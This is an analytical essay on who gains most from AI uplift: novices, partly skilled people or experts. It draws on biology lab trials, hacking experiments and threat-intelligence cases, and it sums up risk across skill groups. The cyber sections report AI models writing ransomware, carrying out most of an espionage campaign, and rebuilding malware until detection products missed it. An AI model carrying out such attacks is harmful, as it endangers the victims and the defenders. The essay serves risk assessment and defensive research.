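Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range if the model's assumptions are right. Under the same model, the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

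The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they registered in advance. A 1.42-fold increase would raise a 7% chance of success to 10%, and a 50% chance to 71%. In the study of written biology questions, AI made novices about three and a half times as accurate. The two figures come from different people and tasks, but the difference is large enough to suggest that scores on written questions are a poor guide to success in the laboratory.

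Participants with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. That count overstates the advantage, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. A separate model, run on each task, gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped people progress.

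Someone who takes four weeks instead of six to learn to grow cells has two more weeks for the rest of the project. But this partial progress didn't lead to more completions within eight weeks, and a longer trial would be needed to find out whether it eventually does.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both virus production and DNA assembly. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, we would expect about four people to have managed both, but nine did. This resembles the version of the violin example in which one novice in ten has good hands.

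### Why both groups preferred YouTube

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. People with AI had several models and may have split their votes among them, but they still spent a good deal of time watching videos. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations are better than text for teaching techniques such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

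This may be one reason AI added so little. The internet group already had a good source of practical demonstrations, so AI could help only with what videos and websites didn't provide. A trial that compared AI with textbooks alone might have found much more uplift, but we would have learned less from it about the real world, where people already have YouTube.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so hard work alone probably doesn't explain the AI users' disappointment.

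The results for basic skills suggest that written help is of some use at the bench. Olvera uses pipetting, the precise transfer of small amounts of liquid, as an example of a skill that looks simple but isn't. In the trial, about four in five novices eventually pipetted to a strict standard of accuracy without a teacher. The median time to do so was three days with the internet and two with AI. More than half of the internet group also learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. These results fit the estimate by Jia and colleagues that people can learn manual techniques on their own within weeks.

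A reader who had worked with DNA made a similar objection under Olvera's essay, saying that ordinary coordination and first-year university knowledge are enough for most of this work. The trial partly supports that view, but the participants who took a standard test of non-verbal reasoning scored about 115, well above the general population's average of 100.

The conditions also differed from those an attacker would face. Participants' work was easier because they had a working laboratory and didn't have to buy anything or hide what they were doing. But they weren't allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions, and a determined person could spend far more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could enable.

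### Did some novices gain more than others?

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's benefit depended on participants' reasoning ability or their experience with biology or language models. They could test this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

In the table below, "AI's effect" is the factor by which AI multiplied a person's odds of success. A figure below 1 means that AI helped people less if they had more of the characteristic.

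| Characteristic | Change in AI's effect for each additional standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology experience | × 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Experience with language models | × 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Non-verbal reasoning | × 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the estimate for biology experience leans towards AI narrowing the gap. Overall, AI multiplied the odds of growing cells successfully by about 1.8. The point estimate for biology experience implies a factor of about 2.6 for someone one standard deviation less experienced than average, and 1.2 for someone one standard deviation more experienced. But at the upper end of the confidence interval the pattern reverses, with a factor of about 1.3 for the less experienced person and 2.4 for the more experienced one. So we can't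 tell from the trial whether AI narrowed or widened the gap, even among these participants.

The trial provides even less evidence about partly skilled people and experts. Participants averaged below 5 on its 30-point scale of biology experience. It compared people with almost no experience to people with slightly more, an extreme case of range restriction.

The estimate for experience with language models points the opposite way from Anand and Idan's finding that students who were better at using AI gained more from it. It isn't strong evidence against that finding, because participants rated their own experience and the four hours of training may have reduced the differences between them. Still, participants who used the models more during the trial weren't significantly more likely to succeed, so heavy use alone didn't seem to be enough.

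Each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully, roughly the same advantage as access to AI. Novices who scored higher did better with or without AI, but there was no sign that AI helped them more than it helped lower scorers. Participants took the test at the end of the trial, so the comparison leaves out most of those who had quit.

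### When the materials were wrong

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, published in November 2026. It focuses on the DNA task, the only one in which people with AI did worse. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and decide how to join them. This step can be done entirely on a computer, so a language model ought to help with it.

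In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those requests counted as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

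| Outcome for the 77 people with AI | People |
| --- | --- |
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right materials and method, but didn't succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 (nearly two-thirds) had made a wrong choice that would have ruined the experiment regardless of their manual skill. In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice, and the original researchers also found that models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Some participants may have misunderstood good advice, so the AI was not necessarily at fault for every wrong choice. But bad advice that novices didn't catch seems to explain a substantial part of the failure.

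Feedback didn't solve the problem. Participants could send in the DNA they had made and learn its exact sequence within a day. The result could show that something had gone wrong, but a novice might not know whether to blame the choice of materials or their own technique. Someone trained in the method would be much more likely to question the choice of materials.

It is tempting to treat the 12 successes among the 29 people with the right materials and method, or 41%, as the success rate for the hands-on work. There are several reasons not to:

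- The 29 people weren't a random sample of the novices. They may have been more careful or more able than those who chose wrongly, in which case 41% is too high for the average novice.
- Nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with the right materials. If none of them could have managed the hands-on work, the rate among all 60 would have been 20%.
- Some of the 17 who failed may have received other bad advice, or found the right materials too late to finish. Their failures would then make novices' hands look less capable than they were.

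Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper bound rather than a clean estimate, but it gives a sense of what better advice might have achieved. If the 31 people who chose wrongly had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the internet group. This calculation is generous, but it shows how the same novices, with no more manual skill, might have produced a very different result.

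We would also need to compare wrong choices in the two groups to know how much harm the bad advice did. People searching the web must have made plenty of mistakes too, since only 14 of them succeeded. In the original analysis, the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, though people with AI made their first request sooner, so AI seems to have helped them start faster but not choose better.

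According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models also performed much worse on badly written prompts, which novices are likely to write. Both improvements should help novices more than experts. But testing a model's advice doesn't show how well a novice could use it in a laboratory, and nobody has published a trial with 2026 models that measures this.

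The reanalysis weakens one argument that AI favours skilled people at the bench, because some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill came from errors that better models can avoid. But manual skill is still needed. The 17 people who had the right materials and method still failed, and most participants who tried the later tasks never finished them.

### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had worked in a wet lab before. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model. Their task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which took about three days. The researchers reject formal hypothesis tests for uplift.

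Three people with AI completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one person without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes these results as consistent with uplift, but they are also consistent with no uplift. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still get at least three of the four first-attempt successes about a quarter of the time.

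An expert also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt. This let the researchers observe more of the procedure, but it makes the completion rates a poor measure of what people can do alone. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much difference, since most people without AI eventually finished it.

The observations are more useful than the totals. In early sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound, and it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Anyone can catch that error by looking at the equipment, but a novice would see no such sign that a material was the wrong choice. The o1 model didn't have the red-button problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Novices had to read all of each answer, where an expert could have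 skipped to the important part.

### What do trained scientists say?

There is little direct evidence on how much AI helps trained people at the bench, but a survey of scientists offers some clues. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, which included a survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said the main bottleneck in their research had moved over the previous two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested ideas.

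This suggests that AI has sped up scientists' thinking and writing more than their experiments. It doesn't show that AI is useless at the bench. Suppose a project takes four weeks to plan and six to carry out. If AI halves the planning and shortens the experiments by one week, the experiments become a bigger bottleneck despite being faster, because their share of the project rises from 60% to 71%.

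Among the scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A novice who didn't know how to check would appear to save more time, but would carry the errors into the laboratory. Hall points out that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist may have to build a predicted protein and test it.

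We can't tell from the survey whether scientists gain more than novices, because it included no novices and didn't measure anyone's performance. The researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted people who use AI a lot. Google also sells AI to scientists, though this would give it little reason to exaggerate AI's limits in the laboratory.

Robots may eventually do some of the work that now requires manual skill. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds automated research systems, told Hall that such systems can still carry out only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. They are also expensive. For now, they are more likely to help a well-funded laboratory than a novice working alone.

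### The trial nobody has published

No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps partly skilled people or experts at the bench. Hong and colleagues mention demonstrations in which trained researchers used AI systems successfully, and suggest that experts benefit more because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their trial could not test it because it included no experts.

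The results from the DNA task suggest that who gains would depend on how often the model recommends the right materials. If it is often wrong, the people who gain would be those who know enough to reject its bad suggestions. If it is usually right, the biggest gains might go to people with practised hands who have never done that procedure, like the cabinetmaker in the violin example.

A trial with partly skilled people could also be much smaller. If AI multiplied everyone's completion rate by 1.42, researchers would need about 3,000 novices who finish 6.6% of the time without AI to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, but only about 450 people who finish 30% of the time without it. Recruiting 450 people with some laboratory experience would still be expensive, but far more realistic than putting 3,000 beginners through eight weeks of laboratory work.

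## Do less-skilled attackers gain most in hacking and fraud?

AI seems to help less-skilled people more than experts with at least one part of hacking, which is working out what an unfamiliar program does. It is less clear whether AI also helps them more with complete attacks, because RAND's trial of such attacks produced few significant results and reports about real attackers have no control group. The newest AI agents may also change the answer, because they can finish a whole practice attack with very little help from the user.

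### Quick feedback

A novice hacker usually gets faster and clearer feedback on mistakes than a novice in a laboratory. A program runs or crashes, and a password opens an account or doesn't. The novice can paste an error message into a chatbot, ask for a correction and try again with little effort or expense, and none of these steps requires manual skill.

If people can test every suggestion, the less skilled gain most, as in the spare-cake example. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a novice who is right 10% of the time alone gains 63 percentage points, and an expert who is right 80% of the time alone gains 14.

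Other parts of an attack give slow feedback or none. Someone who breaks into a company's network may not find out for weeks that they set off an alarm, and the first sign could be an arrest. They also have to choose a target, judge whether the stolen data is worth anything and turn it into money without revealing who they are. Practice exercises usually leave these parts out, so they test the steps where novices should gain most.

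### Experiments with novices and experts

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering, working out how a program works without its original source code. Attackers do this to find *vulnerabilities*, flaws they can exploit, and defenders do it to understand malicious software. Each participant examined two programs, with a language model's help on one chosen at random. The researchers graded the participants' written explanations, and their main measure was the score divided by the time taken (*Humans vs. Machines*, 2026).

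AI raised the novices' rate by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts, whose own rate hardly changed. So the novices must have started at about half the experts' rate. The gap closed whether we measure it as a ratio or a difference. A ceiling effect is less of a worry than usual, because an expert with full marks could still have improved by working faster.

The experts also gained little for other reasons. The model helped most with standard algorithms, which people analysed up to 2.4 times as fast, but experts would probably have recognised many of those anyway. It did worse on large or unusual programs. It also reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist, which made some experts' work worse.

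This is good evidence that the gap narrows, but only for one part of hacking. Breaking into a computer that someone is defending takes much more than understanding a program. Working faster may also matter less to an attacker who has months to spare. And many of the novices were probably closer to partly skilled people than to complete beginners, because Basque and colleagues recruited people who had already used language models for reverse engineering, including students who had taken relevant courses, and relied on participants to describe their own expertise.

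The RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues came closer to testing complete attacks. Its three exercises covered networks, operating systems and software vulnerabilities, and participants with AI used chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest exercise, AI raised novices' completion rate by 13 percentage points more than it raised technical participants'. The margin of error on this difference would be roughly 25 to 31 points either way, assuming that participants were split evenly between the two skill levels and that between a fifth and a half of them finished. The difference is therefore weak evidence that novices gained more, but its lack of statistical significance doesn't show that the groups gained equally.

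Among participants who finished an exercise, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these results weren't significant either. If AI allowed some slower novices to finish who would otherwise have given up, the 2.2 figure would understate how much AI sped up a typical novice.

Refusals probably reduced the gains, since 40% of the participants who met one needed three or more follow-up messages.

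### Results from a hacking competition

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training and runs competitions, reports results from a much larger but non-random comparison in *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. In its NeuroGrid competition in November 2025, teams had three days to solve up to 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 consisted only of humans.

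Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. These ratios suggest that AI narrows the gap in relative terms, but the gap in the number of challenges solved could still widen. If a typical team would solve 2 challenges without AI and a top team 15, the same ratios would give the typical team about 4 extra challenges and the top team about 10. Among the best teams, those with AI also finished challenges three to four times as fast, a larger speed advantage than among teams in general.

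Hack The Box's figures don't show how much the weakest teams gained. Mitchell writes that less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes, which seems to contradict the idea that AI narrowed the gap. Both could be true if teams in the middle gained most. The company does advise employers to use AI to multiply the work of "capable operators in the middle", but its business depends on companies wanting trained staff, so this advice deserves some suspicion. The teams also chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been unusually capable or determined.

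Skilled teams may also adopt agents sooner. In the company's 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. Agents may have helped teams reach the top 25, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to skill the teams already had. But if skilled people are more likely to use the best tools, an experiment that gives everyone the same tool will miss part of their advantage.

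### What real attackers did with AI

Companies that run AI or computing services sometimes publish reports on criminals they have caught using AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a person in Britain who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep programming jobs under false identities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries.

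| Attacker | What AI supplied | What the attacker already had | Where the attempt fell short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ransomware seller | The difficult code and help fixing it | A business plan and access to criminal forums | Couldn't build or fix the software alone, and lost the account |
| North Korean workers | Programming, interview answers and fluent English | The backing of an established state scheme | Needed AI for routine work, and lost their accounts |
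| GTG-1002 | 80 to 90% of the hands-on work | Money, staff and a custom system for directing agents | Broke into only a handful of about 30 targets |
| Firewall attacker | Plans, tools and commands | The ability to run standard hacking tools | Failed against targets with better security |

The firewall case is the most informative about skill because the attacker left notes on what went wrong. AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan or work out why an attempt had failed. When a target had fixed its known vulnerabilities, the attacker usually moved on. AI seems to have let this person attack many more easy targets, but to have helped little against hard ones.

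This attacker was partly skilled and could already automate routine tasks. A complete beginner might have gained less, though we can't tell from this case.

The ransomware seller seems to have known less about the product. Anthropic believes this person couldn't have written the encryption or the code for avoiding detection without Claude, yet the seller was offering the ransomware for $400 to $1,200. That is a large gain in ability, but Anthropic describes no victims, so it's unclear how much harm the ransomware did. The same document describes a developer who understood Windows well and still relied on Claude to write most of the malicious code. For that developer, the gain may have been mostly time.

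GTG-1002, by contrast, was a skilled group. In one type of task, its AI agents worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important secret. Anyone can catch the first error by trying the password, but catching the second requires knowing what is already public and what a government would want to know, which gave skilled operators an advantage.

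The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said in a press article archived in the AI Incident Database that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Anthropic agrees that the group relied mostly on freely available tools. But an experienced group can benefit a great deal without learning anything new if AI does most of its work.

### When easy targets are enough

A criminal looking for money can attack thousands of companies, fail against most of them, and still profit from the few with poor security. AI can therefore be valuable to criminals by helping them attack more companies, even if it doesn't improve their chance of success against any one of them.

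Suppose a novice succeeds against one target in 1,000 and an expert against one in 20, and AI's only effect is to let each try 5,000 targets instead of 20. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of success per target and $n$ is the number of targets.

| | Chance of at least one success, 20 targets | Chance of at least one success, 5,000 targets | Expected successes, 20 targets | Expected successes, 5,000 targets |
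| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 2% | 99% | 0.02 | 5 |
| Expert | 64% | Almost 100% | 1 | 250 |

The novice gains far more in the ability to carry out any successful attack at all, but the expert gains more successes, 249 compared with about 5. The result also depends on having enough easy targets. If a novice has no chance against a well-defended power company, attacking it 5,000 times doesn't help.

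### Ready-made tools

Many beginners don't need AI to write malicious code, because they can get ready-made tools from other criminals. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found little evidence that people were using AI to overcome a lack of skill. Beginners found AI coding tools less useful than existing scripts. Most of those who used AI for programming were already skilled, and they used it for ordinary jobs such as checking code for errors.

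How much AI helps a beginner depends on what the beginner would have used without it. Suppose a beginner would succeed 5% of the time alone, 30% of the time with a purchased tool and 35% of the time with AI. AI then adds 5 percentage points if the beginner would otherwise have bought the tool, and 30 if not. A trial can hardly let its control group shop on criminal forums, so it may overstate how much AI helps real beginners.

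Hughes and colleagues also argue that beginners come to these forums for friendship and status as well as knowledge, and that a chatbot is a poor source of the first two. They found signs that AI models' safeguards were also limiting misuse.

Their study is better evidence about typical criminals than a few striking cases. But it doesn't cover governments or organised crime, and people who have found a profitable use for AI may not want to discuss it on a forum. It also describes early use of AI. Agents that can write and run their own scripts may compete better with ready-made tools than chatbots did.

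### Fraud

Fraud often resembles office work more than hacking does. A convincing email is a finished piece of writing, so Noy and Zhang's findings should carry over fairly well, and someone who writes badly in the victim's language has more to gain than a fluent writer. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had made the most difference to fraudulent emails, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. But criminals had already automated much of this work, so a good deal of the benefit probably went to people with existing schemes. A beginner with a well-written email still needs a list of people to send it to and a way to collect the money.

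The North Korean case fits the workplace evidence even better, because the fraud consisted largely of doing an ordinary job. The workers used to need years of training at elite universities, which limited how many the government could send. Anthropic reports that the workers it observed seemed unable to write basic code or professional messages without Claude, yet they kept their jobs and satisfied their employers. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with active employment. They also got regular feedback from their employers' comments on their work.

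Anthropic inferred their lack of skill from the questions they asked, and good programmers ask chatbots simple questions too. But some questions were as basic as how to use the email program Outlook. If Anthropic is right, AI helped people with little technical skill do work that previously required a trained programmer. They still weren't isolated beginners, since a government was running the scheme.

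Counting how many people click a link in an AI-written email can show that the email is persuasive. To find out whether AI helps less-skilled fraudsters more, researchers would also have to compare emails that people of different skill levels wrote with and without AI.

### Which attackers get caught?

Published cases are a poor guide to which attackers use AI most or gain most from it. Investigators found the firewall attacker's plans, tools and stolen data on a server that anyone could access, but a more careful attacker might have left nothing to find. Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models, so it won't see an attacker who runs another model on their own computer.

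This bias could be large. Suppose that 100 unskilled and 100 skilled attackers use AI, and that investigators catch 40% of the unskilled and 5% of the skilled. Unskilled people would then account for 40 of the 45 published cases, or nearly 90%, although they make up only half of the attackers.

Other kinds of selection could make unskilled attackers seem more successful than they are, or hide them. A beginner who asks a chatbot for help, makes no progress and gives up is unlikely to appear in a case study. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says its cases are the most notable and novel ones the company found and aren't typical. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend.

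Attackers' skill is also becoming harder to judge. Anthropic reports that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because one person with AI can carry out an attack that used to require a team. Some attackers also use stolen access to AI services, so their activity looks like a legitimate customer's. Investigators can therefore mistake a beginner with a good agent for an expert, or fail to connect an expert to the attack.

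### When an agent does most of the work

In the RAND trial, people had a chatbot and up to eight hours, and almost nobody finished the harder exercises. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models from early 2026. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

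If people hand a task entirely to an agent, they all have the agent's chance of success, so those with the lowest chance beforehand gain most. On the harder exercises, novices and technical participants had both started with almost no chance of success, so both had almost the maximum room to improve.

However, the researchers operated the agent themselves, so the result doesn't show how many real novices could do the same. At least one model also built on progress another model had made, and the practice systems had no defenders to notice the attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests because the existing exercises have become too easy for AI.

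When an agent can do only part of an attack, it may increase the advantage of skilled attackers. Suppose an attack has ten steps and an agent can do nine of them perfectly. The operator must do the tenth, avoiding detection, at which a novice succeeds 10% of the time and an expert 70%. Without the agent, the novice has a 20% chance of success on each of the other nine steps and the expert 80%. With it, the novice's completion rate rises from almost zero to 10%, and the expert's from 9% to 70%. The agent makes the novice much more dangerous, but it also widens the gap between them from 9 percentage points to 60.

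The most recent cases include people at both ends of the skill range. Anthropic describes a lone political activist who used Claude to take about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, and argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. But it also describes a Chinese-speaking group with at least two computer engineering students, one of whom had interned at a security company. One of the group's automated systems found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in one month. These students would count as at least partly skilled, and they seem to have gained a great deal.

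Experts' advantage in avoiding detection may not last either. In the same set of cases, a group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence gathering had its AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software. When a product detected it, the agents rebuilt the software until it went undetected. An experienced group designed that system, but a less-skilled attacker who obtained a copy might be able to use it without understanding how it worked.

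## Whose gain adds most to the total risk?

A group of people can gain very little from AI and still add a lot to the danger if the group is large enough. The total depends on four things about each skill group $g$:

$$\text{added risk} = \sum_g N_g \times w_g \times \Delta p_g \times H_g$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of people in the group, $w_g$ is the share who would try to cause harm, $\Delta p_g$ is how much AI raises their chance of success, and $H_g$ is the harm from each success. At best, an uplift trial can measure only $\Delta p_g$.

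### Strength in numbers

A commenter on an online forum used headcounts to argue for paying more attention to novices. If one person in a million would kill on a huge scale given the chance, then with 300 million Americans and 200,000 biology PhDs, there would be an average of 300 willing novices and 0.2 willing PhDs.

If we pretend that an attack is exactly as hard as making the violin, we can use the completion rates from that example to estimate how many of these people would succeed. The commenter gave no figure for partly skilled people, so the 3 million below is an assumption. It equals about 23 years of American biology degrees at the 2022 rate.

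| | People | Willing to try | Rise in completion rate | Added successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 300 million | 300 | 0.00335 | 1.0 |
| Partly skilled people | 3 million | 3 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Experts | 200,000 | 0.2 | 0.078 | 0.016 |

Experts would have to be about 64 times as likely as novices to try before they added as much.

None of these figures is an estimate of real danger. The success rates are invented, one in a million is a guess, and the example counts every American, including young children, as a potential attacker.

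The example shows that the group that poses the most risk without AI may not be the one that contributes most to the added risk from AI. Experts account for just over half of the expected successes without AI (0.037 out of 0.070), but only about 1% of the increase with it.

### What would change the order?

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers. The figures below count the harm from one novice's success as 1.

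| Change to the example | Novices | Partly skilled people | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.016 |
| Novices succeed at each hands-on step 1% of the time, not 10% | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.016 |
| One novice in ten always succeeds at the hands-on steps and the rest never do | 10 | 0.36 | 0.016 |
| An expert's success does 100 times as much harm | 1.0 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| People are likelier to try if they are likelier to succeed | 1.0 | 13 | 1.2 |

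Novices' hands-on skill matters a great deal because the project has two hands-on steps, so their chance of success at each step is squared. If novices succeed at each step 6% of the time, they add only as much to the total risk as partly skilled people. At about 1.2%, they add only as much as experts. A few novices with good hands-on skills could add much more risk than the average novice.

AI might also help experts do more damage in attacks that would have succeeded anyway, an effect the formula leaves out. If AI doubled the harm from every expert success as well as making success more likely, experts would add 0.068 to the total risk instead of 0.016.

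The last row assumes that willingness is proportional to a person's chance of success with AI, so experts are 77 times as likely to try as novices. Partly skilled people then add far more than anyone else, because they are fairly numerous and fairly likely to succeed. But people don't know their real chances. Batalis points out that the mere belief that a chatbot makes biological weapons easier could attract people who had assumed such weapons were out of reach, so overconfident novices might try much more often than their chances justify.

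### A sum with researched figures

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, makes a similar calculation using education statistics, past terrorist cases and surveys of experts. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and estimates the chance that they would cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

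Righetti asks what would happen if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who could make a known virus in a laboratory. AI would also help people plan the rest of an attack. The table gives Righetti's central values, with arrows marking those that change. The last two rows come from multiplying these values together.

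| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People worldwide with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would then overcome the practical obstacles outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of the risk without AI | 74% | 19% | 6% |
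| Share of the added risk | 12% | 67% | 20% |

(Some of the report's tables label the third row as the share of people who would be stopped, but its totals make sense only if this is the share who would succeed.)

As in the invented example, the most highly trained people account for most of the risk without AI but little of the increase with AI. PhDs gain twice as many percentage points in the laboratory as STEM graduates, but there are more than 130 STEM graduates for each PhD.

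This supports paying attention to people without PhDs more strongly than it supports concentrating on novices. The STEM graduates include novices who have studied only bridge engineering, for example, as well as partly skilled people who have spent years in biology laboratories. The "everyone else" group is ten times as large as the STEM graduates but adds less than a third as much to the total risk.

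Righetti estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, before any new safeguards. The 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to about 13% with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimates. The median expert put the rise at 0.2% to 0.6%. That is fairly close to Righetti's estimate, but the reviewers had already seen Righetti's figures and reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

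This result depends heavily on two assumptions. Nearly half of the added risk comes from doubling the share of people without PhDs who would try, and Righetti chose that doubling by judgement. The 10-point gain is also an assumption. If nobody became more willing to try, STEM graduates would need to gain about 4 points to add as much risk as PhDs do. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI didn't raise novices' completion rate at all, and a 10-point rise is close to the largest that the trial's margin of error allows. However, the trial's tasks and participants differed from Righetti's, and it used AI models from 2025.

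### People who give up

Most would-be attackers probably wouldn't keep trying for long. Of those who put in at least a month, Righetti estimates that 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Righetti based these figures on past plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, and roughly checked them against how soon people abandon diets and gym memberships.

In the survey, the median estimate of a STEM graduate's chance of laboratory success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. People who would persist for at least a year therefore account for 63% of the expected successes among STEM graduates, although they are a small minority of those who start.

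If this is right, AI could add risk just by saving time. Suppose learning the work takes a year alone and six months with AI. The share of people who last long enough doubles, from 8% to 16%, even if AI teaches them nothing they couldn't eventually have learned. A trial would miss this if it gave everyone plenty of time and counted only completions, or if it ended before either group could finish.

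### Does a long project favour experts?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the greater danger comes from many people with few resources or a few with many. In their model, an attacker must complete every step in a chain. An attacker's "power" determines the chance of success at each step, and power follows a power law, so weak attackers vastly outnumber strong ones.

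According to *Who Should We Fear More*, if an attack happened, the attacker would probably be powerful, even though weaker attackers are more numerous. But as attacks require fewer steps, weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely source.

To see why in a simpler version, suppose there are 100 weak attackers for every strong one, and that a weak attacker succeeds at each step 50% of the time and a strong one 90%.

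| Steps | Expected successes, 100 weak attackers | Expected successes, 1 strong attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.73 |

If AI did five of the ten steps for everyone, the weak attackers would add about 3 successes and the strong attacker about 0.24. The headcount argument is therefore much stronger if AI can take over whole steps than if it only gives advice and the chain remains long.

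The result also depends on the steps being about equally hard. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that one step, finding out how a newly designed organism would spread in the real world, is far harder than the rest. He says nobody can calculate this because it depends mostly on the environment, not the organism. Finding out takes a large, expensive research programme, and AI can't supply the missing data. On this view, neither novices nor lone PhDs could cause a global catastrophe with a new organism, so nearly all the danger comes from well-resourced groups that intend harm.

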